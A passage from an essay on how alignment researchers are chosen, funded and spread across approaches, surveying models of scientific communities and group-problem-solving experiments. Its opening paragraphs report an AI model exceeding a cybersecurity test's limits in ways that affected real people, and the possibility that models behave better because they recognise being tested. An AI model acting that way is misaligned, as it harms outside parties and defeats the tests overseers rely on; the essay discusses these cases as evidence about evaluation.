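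Even finished alignment research can be hard to judge. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

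If specialists can't confidently rule out misalignment in a model, they will also struggle to tell which training method prevented it, and so which researchers deserve a job or a grant. The review is only indirect evidence of low power, because it assesses an argument about models and doesn't cover how anyone chooses researchers. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked from a single document. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

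A dispute from the same month shows how two very different methods could earn the same score. The UK AI Security Institute had tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model exceeded the test's limits in ways that affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models knew they were being tested. If the models knew, a training method that changed nothing important could look like a success. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

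Power is higher where feedback is quick and measurable, as it is for defences against prompts designed to get forbidden answers from a model. Suppose fair evaluators in such an area accept 20 percent of worse candidates and reject 40 percent of better ones. Favouritism would then have to exceed 0.67 before the better approach could lose, compared with 0.11 in the worked case. Like-minded hiring is much less dangerous there, at least for questions that researchers can really answer with quick tests.

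### Where the comparison with alignment fails

Alignment researchers do change their minds mid-career, and many came to the field from other work. Such changes of mind could help a better approach survive if researchers follow evidence, or eliminate it if they follow fashion. In *Beetles*, an earlier version of the paper, Akerlof and Michaillat (2017) explored something close to this by letting some students defect to the other paradigm. In that version, favouritism raises or lowers error rates by a fixed number of percentage points instead of scaling them.

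If a few students defect from their mentor's paradigm, one paradigm still dominates, but a minority always survives and can grow again if evaluation improves. When many defect, the starting shares no longer affect the long-run outcome. Suppose evaluators can't tell which paradigm is better and pass half of all candidates on average, but raise a candidate's chance by 10 percentage points for sharing their paradigm and lower it by 10 for not sharing it. The field then splits evenly in the long run if more than one student in ten defects. If evaluation favours the better paradigm even slightly, that much defection gives it a majority whatever its starting share. A mentor who encourages a few students to disagree may therefore do more for the field than one who tries to judge candidates with perfect neutrality.

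The model also has only two paradigms, while alignment has several approaches, some of which work well together. A new approach usually starts with a handful of people, far below any plausible tipping point. But if no approach has a majority, no single camp supplies most of the evaluators. The two-paradigm equations don't show which of these effects matters more.

In the model, a rejected candidate leaves science. In practice, someone turned down by one alignment programme can apply to another, join a university group or an AI company, or work independently for a while. If the same mix of people judges the second attempt, the worse approach still gains. At a 10 percent share with ε = 0.2, two independent attempts raise the pass rates to about 78 percent for better candidates and 82 percent for worse ones, so better candidates need a route with different judges.

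The assumption that evaluators are drawn at random is also unrealistic, since a few people may make most of the decisions in a small field. σ must then be the share of those few people who work on the better approach. An approach could have 40 percent of a field's researchers and still shrink if only 10 percent of those who choose newcomers work on it.

### Approaches that are easy to pass on

Even without favouritism, a worse approach can win if it trains more students. *Beetles* includes a version in which the two camps train students at different rates. Without bias, the worse paradigm takes over if its scientists train more than (1 − α)/β times as many students as the others. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.5, they need to train just over 20 percent more. In alignment, an approach whose work divides neatly into ten-week projects could easily have such an advantage over one that takes a year to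 learn.

O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, asked whether the way research groups form and dissolve could also select for caution. Her simulation had 100 groups, each equally likely to be cautious or risk-taking. Cautious projects succeeded 80 percent of the time and earned one unit of credit. Risky ones succeeded much less often but earned more credit when they did, and some risk-taking groups had better prospects than others. In every round, one of the older groups closed. A student from a group with a lot of accumulated credit then started a new group in the same style.

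Risk-taking did better than its average return would suggest. In one setting, where a risky success earned 10 units, the average risk-taking group could expect about 0.5 units a round and the average cautious group about 0.8, yet the two styles took over equally often. This happened because only the most successful groups place students, and the very top groups are mostly risk-takers whose ideas have worked. Fiercer competition strengthened this effect, contrary to the common view that competition makes scientists play safe.

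The advantage shrinks if students can't inherit their adviser's success. When a risky success earns 7 units, the best risk-taking groups succeed 18 percent of the time and can expect 1.26 units a round, compared with 0.8 for a cautious group. A student who takes over such a group's line of work keeps that lead, but one who has to find a new risky idea can expect only about 0.36 units. When students had to start afresh, cautious science usually took over, although nobody in the model preferred it.

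An alignment student who has learned a good way of testing language models can apply it to each new model, but can't repeat a mentor's rare theoretical insight. Fellowships that place newcomers with successful mentors could therefore shift the field towards repeatable work even if their selectors had no preference between approaches. O'Connor offers the model as a possible explanation of conservatism and doesn't claim that it describes any actual science. The model also leaves out the pressure on junior researchers to publish quickly, which would probably favour caution further.

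### Funders who choose among honest researchers

A funder can change a field's methods without changing anyone's mind. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) begins with drugs that doctors hoped would prevent heart attacks by suppressing irregular heartbeats. In the 1970s and 1980s, cardiologists disagreed about how to test these drugs. A group around Harvard wanted to measure patients' survival, which would take years, while others checked whether the irregular heartbeats stopped, which took days or weeks.

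Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quick measure, who had sincerely believed in it before any company paid them. They published a lot, chaired conferences and sat on advisory panels, and their measure became the standard one. When one of them, Robert Winkle, found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. A large trial eventually found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly many more.

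Holman and Bruner then adapted Zollman's bandit model. Twenty researchers choose between option A, which succeeds half the time, and option B, which succeeds 45 percent of the time. Each researcher measures success differently, and some of their methods make B look better than A. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of someone already there, most likely someone who runs many trials. A company that wants the community to choose B pays for extra trials by researchers whose methods favour B. It never alters a result, but the researchers it funds produce more of the shared data and train more of the newcomers. This funding made the community less likely to settle on A, and more money reduced the chance further.

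An independent funder that supported the most productive researchers often chose people whom the company had made productive, and the community did even worse. The funder improved the outcome when it judged productivity without counting company-funded trials.

This mechanism can easily operate even when funders want the true answer, as most funders of alignment research presumably do, unlike a company with a drug to sell, which wants a particular one. It needs only a funder who steadily prefers some methods. Grants often last a year or two, so funders have reason to prefer methods that give results within that time. A model's behaviour in a safety test may be like the suppression of irregular heartbeats in a drug trial, in that it is easy to measure and plausibly connected with what matters, but not the same thing. Dan Hendrycks describes this kind of selection when he complains that Anthropic's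 leadership and sympathetic grantmakers caused the surge of interpretability work. If a funder's preferred methods are the more accurate ones, the same mechanism should improve the field.

The simulations also showed a drawback of variety. Even without a company, the community became less reliable as its methods grew more varied, because some methods were misleading and newcomers copied them. When every researcher used the same sound method, the company had nobody to favour. A field with trustworthy standards of evidence gains from making everyone use them. Alignment lacks such standards for its hardest questions, so it has less reason to insist on one method for those questions.

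### The case for like-minded minorities

Favouritism by a minority can protect its approach when that approach is the better one. *Beetles* also considers camps that differ in bias. Suppose fair evaluation gives better candidates a 10-point advantage, and evaluators from the worse camp shift each candidate's chance by 10 points in favour of their own side. If evaluators from the better camp are fair, their paradigm needs half the field to survive. If they also favour their own side by 10 points, it needs 25 percent, and at 20 points, it needs about 17 percent.

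In *Challenging the Consensus*, Heydari Fard (2025) tested whether such a group should also stick together. In her simulation, 40 agents, each with four neighbours, search for good solutions to a problem with ten interacting parts. Changing one part often makes a solution worse, even when a much better combination exists. The majority has settled on a solution that scores 0.290, while a minority of 20 percent has one that scores 0.619. Agents copy a neighbour whose solution looks better, and if none does, they try changing one part of their own. Because agents also like to agree with neighbours in their own group, the score an agent perceives is half the solution's true score plus half the fraction of its neighbours who belong to its group and share the solution.

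The whole population ended up with the better solution in 25 percent of runs when the minority was scattered at random, and in 88 percent when the minority sat together. Perceived scores explain most of the difference. A minority member with no like-minded neighbours perceives a score of 0.5 × 0.619, or 0.31. A majority neighbour who agrees with three of its four neighbours perceives 0.5 × 0.290 + 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.52, so the isolated member switches to the worse solution. At the edge of a cluster, a minority member with three like-minded neighbours perceives 0.68, so the majority neighbour copies the better solution.

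Clustering helped minorities spread better solutions but not worse ones, and only if the minority agreed among themselves from the start. It also slowed agreement a great deal. Most of the benefit came from protecting the minority from pressure to conform. Without that pressure, the better solution had a reasonable chance of spreading even from a scattered minority.

Zollman's work on stubborn agents supports recruiting people with strong convictions into an unpopular field, and clustering adds a reason to keep them together. In alignment's early years, a lone alignment researcher in an ordinary AI laboratory would have felt constant pressure to work on something else. Similarly, an unpopular approach within alignment may do better with its own institute than with one supporter in each large team.

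In the worked case, the Akerlof–Michaillat equations also imply that separate institutions help the better paradigm. With a 10 percent share and ε = 0.2, the better paradigm dies out if everyone draws evaluators from the same pool. If each camp evaluates only its own students, 68 percent of the better paradigm's students pass, compared with 60 percent of the worse paradigm's, so the better paradigm grows. But the minority would need its own money and posts, which are hard to get if a single funder supports most of the field.

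Heydari Fard only rearranged a fixed set of people, so these results, like Fazelpour and Rubin's on cliques, don't support giving an entire field the same outlook. Clustering also had a negligible effect while the majority was still exploring, so it offers little benefit in parts of alignment where opinion hasn't settled.

Her agents also see the true score of any solution they try or copy, distorted only by conformity. That is probably why clustering helped good minority solutions and not bad ones. A like-minded group in alignment should also fail to spread a bad idea where tests are quick and reliable. But where the tests are as weak as METR's reviewers suggest, outsiders have no such score to judge by, and a close-knit group could preserve or spread a bad approach as easily as a good one.

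## Models of dividing researchers among approaches

Researchers who agree about which approach is most likely to work still have reason not to all work on it. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) illustrates this with a story about chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. They all use the photographs, because they agree that any single chemist has a better chance that way. They still have not found the structure, because only model-building could have revealed it.

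The chemists judged the two methods correctly, but each made the mistake of choosing as if nobody else were working on the problem. Once many people use the better method, one more adds little, while somebody who tries the neglected method may add a lot.

### Ten researchers and two approaches

Suppose exactly one of two approaches to an alignment problem can work. Approach A is the right one with probability 0.7 and approach B with probability 0.3. If n people work on the right approach, they solve the problem with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ, as if each of them had an independent one-in-five chance. People on the wrong approach never solve it. With n of ten people on A,

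chance of success = 0.7 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰⁻ⁿ)

| People on A | People on B | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 62% |
| 9 | 1 | 67% |
| 7 | 3 | 70% |
| 5 | 5 | 67% |
| 2 | 8 | 50% |

The tenth person on A adds 1.9 percentage points to the field's chance of success, while the first person on B adds 6. The best split is seven people on A and three on B.

If ten recruits all believe A is more likely to work and each follows that belief, they all choose A and the field succeeds 62 percent of the time. If three of them wrongly believed B was more likely to work, the field would succeed 70 percent of the time. Some disagreement therefore helps, even though some people are mistaken, but if eight of the ten preferred B, the field would do worse than if everyone had agreed on A.

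Kitcher gives a general condition for splitting. If the two approaches are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, N people are available, and k measures how quickly an approach responds to extra effort, a community should divide when

ln p₁ − ln p₂ < kN

In this case, k is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. The left side is 0.85 and the right side is 2.2, so ten people should split between A and B. Four people should all work on A, and a group of five should assign one person to B.

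Dividing researchers helps more in a larger field. Twenty people succeed 69 percent of the time if they all work on A, and 90 percent if they split twelve and eight between two approaches.

### Credit as a reason to spread out

Kitcher then imagined chemists who care only about winning a prize for solving the problem. If a method succeeds, each chemist using it is equally likely to win the prize. A chemist's chance of winning is therefore the method's chance of success divided by the number of chemists using it, which makes crowded methods less attractive.

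If all twenty people in the larger version of the worked case work on A, each has a 3.5 percent chance of winning the prize, and the first to switch to B would have a 6 percent chance. People keep switching until sixteen are on A and four are on B, when nobody gains by moving. This raises the field's chance of success from 69 percent to 86 percent, although all twenty people still think A is the likelier approach. People who share a belief may therefore work on different approaches, so the approach link can fail even where recruiters select strictly on belief.

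Credit doesn't always have this effect. With only ten people, each has a 6.2 percent chance of winning the prize by working on A and would have a 6 percent chance as the only person on B, so nobody moves.

Science usually gives nearly all the credit to the first person to make a discovery. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains this custom as a way to divide effort among research programmes for society's benefit. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, doubt this explanation because of how news of discoveries spreads through a scientific community. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that the argument assumes findings will replicate, even though rewarding only the first discoverer discourages others from checking them. This objection matters for alignment, where Navaie's small sample suggests that replication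 is rare.

Kitcher also assumes that everyone can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. Nobody can yet do this reliably for alignment's hardest questions, so credit depends on the opinions of reviewers, employers and funders. If most of them favour A, working on B may bring less credit even when few people are doing it, which would remove the incentive to spread out.

People who care more about solving the problem than about the prize can do even better. Kitcher calls them altruistically rational. If all ten researchers are on A, one who wants the field to succeed can see that moving to B would raise the field's chance of success from 62 to 67 percent. Two more have reason to follow, but a fourth does not, so the field stops at the best split, with three on B. This favours recruiting by persuasion, because someone who joins out of fear of a catastrophe should care more about whether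 anyone prevents it than about who does. But they would need to know roughly how many people work on each approach, and be willing to spend years on one they expect to fail.

### Searching a landscape of approaches

In the worked case, everyone knows the options. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, instead modelled researchers who have to search for good approaches. Their landscape is a grid of 10,201 squares. Each square is an approach, with similar approaches next to each other, and its height represents the importance of what researchers can learn there. Most of the grid is flat, with two hills. Researchers start on the flat part and know only about the squares next to them.

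Weisberg and Muldoon compared three kinds of researcher. "Controls" ignore everyone else and try to climb. "Followers" prefer squares that others have already visited, and "mavericks" avoid those squares. Ten controls found both peaks in 95 percent of runs, but averaged about 6,000 rounds when they succeeded. Ten mavericks found both in 99 percent of runs and took about 80 rounds. Ten followers never found both.

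In Weisberg and Muldoon's model, adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the share of worthwhile approaches that the group explored from 17 to 28 percent, partly because followers reached some of these approaches by copying the mavericks. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that a mixture of many followers and a few mavericks is probably best, since being a maverick takes more resources, though they assumed this and did not model it.

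Thoma (2014) pointed out in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited* that, without this cost, groups of only mavericks did better than any mixture. The original model therefore supports avoiding other people's approaches but doesn't show that a field needs both kinds of researcher. Thoma also found the followers implausible, because they spend much of their time repeating work when they could read the results.

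In Thoma's own model, nobody deliberately repeats work. "Explorers" look for approaches far from other people's, while "extractors" look for new approaches close to other people's best results. When researchers could move only one square at a time, groups made up only of explorers made faster early progress than mixed groups. When researchers could see and move at least three squares away, mixed groups did best, because extractors could follow up what explorers had found.

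Mixing also made progress more predictable. With a range of ten squares, Thoma found that the share of the total value discovered after 150 rounds had a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points for groups of extractors alone and 3.1 points for groups with 40 percent explorers. But each extractor discovered more than four times as much as each explorer, so people who wanted to make important discoveries themselves would have little reason to explore. A recruiter who judged people by their individual results would take only extractors, and the group would lose the explorers who made the extractors productive.

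Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found errors in the code of Weisberg and Muldoon's original model. Control agents on flat ground stood still 98 percent of the time, although Weisberg and Muldoon's article said they kept walking. Alexander and colleagues also tried ten agents who wandered at random on flat ground and climbed any hill they reached, and these found both peaks in about 99 percent of runs, after 249 steps on average. Even agents who walked in straight lines and ignored the hills did better than the controls.

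These groups were uniform in that everyone followed the same rule, but they still covered the landscape well because their members started in different places and went in different directions. A field whose members all choose projects in the same way may therefore explore widely if they start with different skills and problems, but it will explore less if they also start with the same project.

Alexander and colleagues also argue that, on landscapes with many peaks and more dimensions, learning from others and dividing labour help only in particular circumstances, which researchers may have no way of recognising. Devezer, Nardin and colleagues (2018), in *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework*, instead modelled scientists who propose statistical models and test them against the current consensus. Some refine the consensus, some test its limits, some ignore it and some repeat the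 previous experiment. Those who proposed new ideas sped up discovery, and a mixture of all four kinds gave the best balance between finding the truth early, keeping it once found and getting reproducible results. The best mixture therefore depends partly on how researchers in a field weigh these goals.

### The Hong–Page theorem

People who argue for diverse teams often cite a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004, with the slogan "diversity trumps ability." It concerns problem solvers who work in relay, where one improves a proposed solution until stuck and then another takes over. The group stops when nobody can improve it further.

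Hong and Page proved that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently large random group drawn from a large enough pool of candidates will do better than an equally large group of the individually best candidates. They assumed that no single solver can reach the best solution from every starting point, and that wherever the group gets stuck short of the best solution, some available type of solver can improve on it. They also assumed that one type has the best average performance and that every type has some chance of being drawn for the random group.

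For example, suppose the best type of solver succeeds from nine of ten starting points and another type succeeds from eight, but they get stuck in different places. Ten copies of the best solver would still fail from one starting point in ten, while a team with one solver of each type would always succeed, because whenever one gets stuck, the other can finish.

The theorem depends on this copying. A very large pool contains many solvers of the best type, so the top candidates are all identical, while the random group is large enough to include every type it needs. The theorem's conditions already guarantee that the random group can reach the best solution and that the copies of the best solver cannot. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem's mathematical content is trivial and that it doesn't support the claims people make about real human groups.

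The theorem therefore gives little reason to choose alignment researchers at random. A hiring committee chooses from a limited number of people, and its best candidates usually differ in some useful ways. The theorem does show that ability adds nothing once everyone gets stuck in the same place. Whether recruits who share a view of AI risk would all get stuck in the same place is an empirical question. The theorem also assumes that solvers always recognise an improvement, which alignment researchers often can't do.

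### Copying what looks successful

Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, simulated scientists who can't see how good their theories really are. Between 20 and 200 agents studied an artificial world with patches of regularity surrounded by noise. Each agent ran experiments, and its theory was a small neural network that it trained to predict the results. Agents also shared data and copied parts of one another's theories.

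The agents judged a theory by how well it fitted the data they had collected. Louis and Dubova also tested it against the simulated world itself. Across 2,301 simulations with randomly chosen settings, the theories on average fitted the agents' data better than they fitted the world, even when agents learned nothing from one another. The gap grew as the world became more complex.

They then examined success bias, the tendency to copy whichever theory currently looks most successful. Its correlation with real performance depended on which of a community's theories they measured.

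| Theories | Correlation of success bias with real performance |
|---|---|
| Worst quarter | +.36 |
| Community average | −.052 |
| Best quarter | −.57 |

Success bias removed bad theories but also kept the best ones from developing, and average quality barely changed. Apparent performance improved slightly (r = .17), so a community that judged itself by its own data would have thought the copying was working.

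Copying also made the theories more alike. The median distance between the predictions of agents studying the same part of the world was 5.45 when success bias was strong and 20.74 when it was weak. Strong success bias did harm even in communities that were good at telling which theories were better. These communities developed fewer new theories, and their best theories had a median error of about 88, compared with 68 in communities without success bias.

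In another experiment, Louis and Dubova ran a computer search for the social habits that would make theories look most successful. The search selected strong success bias and very flexible theories, which fit noise easily. Compared with communities given random settings, the resulting communities ranked at the 81st percentile for apparent success and the 32nd for real success.

The results matter for alignment if its researchers also judge methods by imperfect tests. A training method that scores well on today's models may attract newcomers, mentors and grants before anyone knows whether it works on more capable ones. Recruiting people who already admire the field's best-known work would probably strengthen this tendency, though Louis and Dubova did not model recruitment.

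The task determines whether losing the best theories matters more than removing the worst. Louis and Dubova expect success bias to do the most harm where progress depends on the best solution, and to be more useful where avoiding failures matters most. Alignment includes both kinds of task. If one excellent method could protect every advanced system, the field should worry about losing it. If each developer chooses its own method and the worst choice could cause a catastrophe, getting everyone to copy a decent method may be worth some loss of originality.

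All the agents in a simulation had the same degree of success bias, so the results don't show how a community with varying degrees of bias would do. Each agent could also hold only one theory at a time and could only fit statistical patterns.

Copying the best available solution can lead a field to miss a better one, even when everyone judges the current solutions correctly. Suppose a field has three methods that score 50, 60 and 70. Small changes could raise the second method's score to 90, but the third's only to 75. If everyone copies the current best, they all end up at 75. If people copy any method better than their own, some will work on the second and may find the improvement to 90. They need enough time to develop it before they next compare scores, or they too will switch to the third.

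Under this rule, researchers never have to accept a worse method than the one they have, but they do have to pass up the best one available. People who always copy the best can take advantage of the others' exploration. A field could follow the rule without recruiting anyone new, for instance by telling fellows to build on any promising project instead of the most admired one.

### One AI tool for everyone

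Researchers may also do similar work because they all consult the same AI system. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin's *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (August 2026) simulates 100 researchers whose plans each consist of 20 yes-or-no decisions. The value of a decision can depend on up to nine others, so a choice that improves one plan may worsen another. In each round, researchers copy a more successful colleague, change a decision within their own expertise, or ask an AI tool for advice.

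The tool advises on ten of the 20 decisions. In the simplest version, it recommends that everyone copy the choices of whoever is currently doing best, whatever the person asking has chosen for the other ten. This reduced the variety of plans by 25 percent on average.

The loss of variety was not always harmful. When the ten decisions the tool advised on were largely independent of the others, moderate use of the tool led to better final plans. When they were closely connected to the others, the advice was useless at best, and heavy use left the community worse off than having no tool. Communities of researchers with broad expertise often gained early on but ended up with worse plans than they would have found without it.

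Fazelpour and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, the tool based its advice on a researcher chosen at random from the top tenth, instead of always on the leader. This helped only when the two sets of decisions were largely independent. In the other, the tool recommended whichever single change would most improve the user's plan. This helped in a much wider range of conditions and, when researchers used it sparingly, preserved or slightly increased variety.

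The personalised tool is highly idealised, because its advice is based on each researcher's whole plan and the true effect of every change. Researchers in the model also recognise bad advice immediately and lose only the time spent asking. In alignment, both the researchers and the tool may be wrong about a method, so uniform advice could do more damage than it does in the simulations.

If the model is roughly right, recruiting people with different beliefs won't keep a field varied when they all get their research plans from the same system. A course or mentor that gives every newcomer the same advice could have a similar effect. Standard advice is probably safe for parts of a project that hardly depend on the rest, such as how to store data. It is riskier for choosing how to measure success, because the measure should suit the approach.

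### When a field should concentrate

The worked case favours splitting partly because B has a reasonable chance of being right. If A's chance of being right is above about 88 percent, all ten people should work on A. At 95 percent, ten people on A succeed 85 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent if one of them moves to B. A group of twenty should put at least one person on B unless A's chance of being right is nearly 99 percent.

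These thresholds make overconfidence harmful. If ten people think A is 95 percent likely to be right when the evidence supports only 70 percent, they will all work on it and miss the eight points they could have gained by splitting up. Like-minded recruits may become overconfident in this way if they treat one another's agreement as independent evidence.

Doubt about A also doesn't justify trying every alternative. Suppose the remaining 30 percent is divided among ten approaches, each with a 3 percent chance of being right. One person working on any of these adds only 0.6 percentage points to the chance of success, less than the tenth person adds on A, so all ten should work on A. The field would need sixteen people before anyone should work on another approach. Spreading people across all eleven approaches would raise the effective number of approaches but lower the chance of success.

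Some approaches also need many people before they produce much. Kitcher models this with a curve that rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. If an approach needs m people to reach its full potential, the chance that n people succeed when it is the right one is

(3n² − 2n³/m) / m², for n up to m

If each approach needs ten people, assigning all ten researchers to A gives a 70 percent chance of success. Moving three of them to B lowers the chance to 61 percent, because three people achieve little on B and A loses people it needs. In alignment, this could apply to an approach that requires a large engineering team or expensive experiments.

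With approaches like these, researchers competing for credit can all get stuck on one approach. Suppose there are twenty people and each approach needs five. If all twenty work on A, each has a 3.5 percent chance of the prize. One person who moved to B alone would have only a 3.1 percent chance, but if two moved together, each would have a 5.3 percent chance. Kitcher suggests that laboratory heads may solve this problem when they can take their staff with them. A new approach to alignment may similarly need a small team that starts together, because a researcher joining alone would have good reason to stay away.

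### Short deadlines

Lack of time is probably the best argument for concentrating researchers on a few approaches. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All its authors now think that AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. If human alignment researchers have to finish their work before then, they may have about a year.

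Suppose the figures in the worked case describe three years of work, and that effort adds up, so ten people working for one year do as much as five working for two.

| Time available | All ten on A | Seven on A, three on B | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 62% | 70% | Seven and three |
| Two years | 54% | 56% | Eight and two |
| One year | 37% | 34% | All on A |

If less than about 15 months remain, all ten people should work on A, because they don't have time to reach the point where extra effort on A adds little. Ten recruits with the same beliefs would then make the best choice without coordinating.

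A larger field has less reason to concentrate on one approach. By the same arithmetic, 100 people with one year should put 56 on A and 44 on B. This assumes that extra people can make up for having less time. They can when the work divides into separate tasks, but not when each experiment depends on the last.

The forecast is also uncertain. If one year and three years are equally likely, and researchers can't change approach later, the best split for ten researchers is eight on A and two on B. This gives them a 52 percent chance of success, compared with 50 percent if all ten work on A.

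If people could switch freely, all ten should start on A, and five should move to B after about 14 months if the problem is still unsolved. This gives the best possible result for either deadline, but it requires people who are able and willing to move. A field that has recruited only people committed to A may have nobody who can start work on B, so a sensible early decision to concentrate on A could become permanent.

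The case for concentrating also depends on how much a wrong consensus would cost. In Kitcher's model of choosing between two theories, everyone working on the true theory gains u₁, and everyone working on the false one loses u₁. Dividing the work brings a smaller gain, u₂, if it settles which theory is right, and nothing otherwise. If the theories are true with probabilities q₁ and q₂, and a true theory has probability p of overcoming its problems, dividing is better when

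p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁

If the two theories have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and p = 0.5, dividing is worthwhile when u₂ is more than a fifth of u₁. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, u₂ must be more than four fifths of u₁. A deadline leaves less time to settle the question, which lowers p and favours concentrating. But if acting on the wrong theory would be catastrophic rather than wasteful, the loss from concentrating is larger than Kitcher's u₁, which strengthens the case for dividing.

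AI that can replace the best human researchers could also do alignment research. That would give the field far more labour, and larger fields gain more from dividing their labour among approaches. But many copies of one AI system would probably share the same beliefs about which approach is most likely to work. If each copy acted on those beliefs, they would all choose A, so somebody would have to assign some of them to B.

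## Laboratory experiments on groups that solve problems

Every model so far makes assumptions about how people copy, explore and change their minds, but experimenters can watch people do these things. In a typical experiment, participants at networked computers search for the best answer to a puzzle, and the experimenter controls who can see whose attempts.

### Contact between problem solvers

In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) asked people to guess numbers and showed them their own scores and those of their neighbours in a network. Group members tended to settle on similar answers even when a different answer was just as good. According to *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, a review by Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), densely connected groups did best when scores rose steadily towards a single peak, because good guesses spread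 quickly. On harder puzzles with several peaks, groups with mostly local links did better because they kept considering more alternatives. Only the result on the harder puzzles resembles the Zollman effect.

In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) found the opposite on a puzzle that should have favoured slow communication. In 256 web experiments, groups of 16 searched a two-dimensional map for the most rewarding spot, and the groups in which information travelled fastest did best. Sharing information also worked better than searching alone, because good solutions could spread. The network affected both how much each person chose to explore and how soon they heard about other people's finds.

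Later experiments haven't settled the matter. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* describes a data science competition in which groups with slower communication won every trial, on both their best solution and their average one. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration:exploitation problems* reports an experiment with 1,620 people in which groups gained from having a few well-connected members at the centre, but only when information flowed both ways along each link. A field in which newcomers read a few prominent writers, who rarely read the newcomers, has mostly one-way links.

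### Discoveries that build on one another

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, used a task that rewards combining discoveries. They divided 144 students into 24 groups of six and asked them to develop a remedy for a virtual virus. The students started with six ingredients and mixed three to make a remedy. Two of the possible mixtures each unlocked a new ingredient and began a separate path, A or B, on which better mixtures unlocked further ingredients. After three steps along either path, students could advance only by combining ingredients from both.

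Players had 72 trials of 25 seconds each. In half of the groups, everyone saw everyone else's results. Each of the other groups consisted of three pairs. For the first 36 trials, these players saw only their partner's results, and after that they occasionally visited another pair for three trials.

None of the 12 fully connected groups took both paths to the third step, but seven of the 12 partly connected groups did. The fully connected groups scored higher early on, then reached their best remedy after 35 trials on average and stopped improving. Players usually adopted a good new ingredient within two trials of its discovery, so the whole group soon followed one path. Anyone who went back to try the other path would have scored lower for a while. Twelve groups per treatment are too few to estimate the success rates precisely, but a difference of seven to none is unlikely to be due to chance.

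In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs had taken the same path and had nothing to combine. That is about as many as chance predicts. If each pair is equally likely to take either path, all three will take the same one a quarter of the time. If a shared leaning gave every pair a 90 percent chance of taking path A, they would all take the same path 73 percent of the time, and keeping them apart would do little good. Such a leaning can come from a trivial preference. More groups completed path A than path B, and Derex and Boyd suspect that players liked putting warm-coloured ingredients together. Separate alignment institutes would have the same difficulty if they all hired people who favoured the same methods.

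### Breaks in contact

Members of a group can also work alone for a while between exchanges. In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) asked groups of three to find the shortest route through 25 cities, with 17 rounds for each map. In some groups, members saw one another's routes every round. In others, they saw them every third round or never. In a second set of trials, participants could save their best route and reload it.

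| Contact | Found the shortest route | Different routes tried | Found the shortest route, with saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 | 39.1% |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | 39.3% |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 | 38.1% |

Without saving, groups with occasional contact found the shortest route more often than groups in constant contact, and their average route was just as good. They also found the shortest route more often than groups with no contact, though that difference could be chance, and the groups with no contact had a worse average route. Occasional contact helped even the person who already had the best route, probably because a worse route could include a good stretch that the best one lacked.

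Taking breaks from contact no longer helped when participants could save their best route and return to it. Those who could save tried 20 to 29 percent fewer routes, so they had less to show one another when they did make contact. Alignment researchers can nearly always return to their earlier methods and code, so they are more like the participants who could save. A programme that keeps its fellows apart for a few months may gain little if they all spend the time refining the approaches they arrived with.

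### Accuracy and variety in judgements

*The kind of group you want to belong to* (Jönsson, Hahn and Olsson, 2015) reports two experiments on groups that had to estimate something rather than build a solution. Groups connected in a small-world network, in which most links are local and a few reach further, were more accurate than groups connected in a complete network.

Jönsson and colleagues explain this with equations that relate a group's accuracy to its members' accuracy and their diversity. For a group that averages its members' estimates, one standard version is

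squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − variance of their estimates

Suppose the true answer is 100 and three people guess 80, 90 and 130. Their average squared error is 467 and the variance of their guesses is also 467, so the two cancel and the group's average is exactly right. Three people who all guess 110 are closer on average, with a squared error of 100 each, but the group's average is off by 10. Conversation reduces both the average squared error and the variance, because people correct bad guesses and also become more alike. A network helps the group when it reduces the error by more than it reduces the variance.

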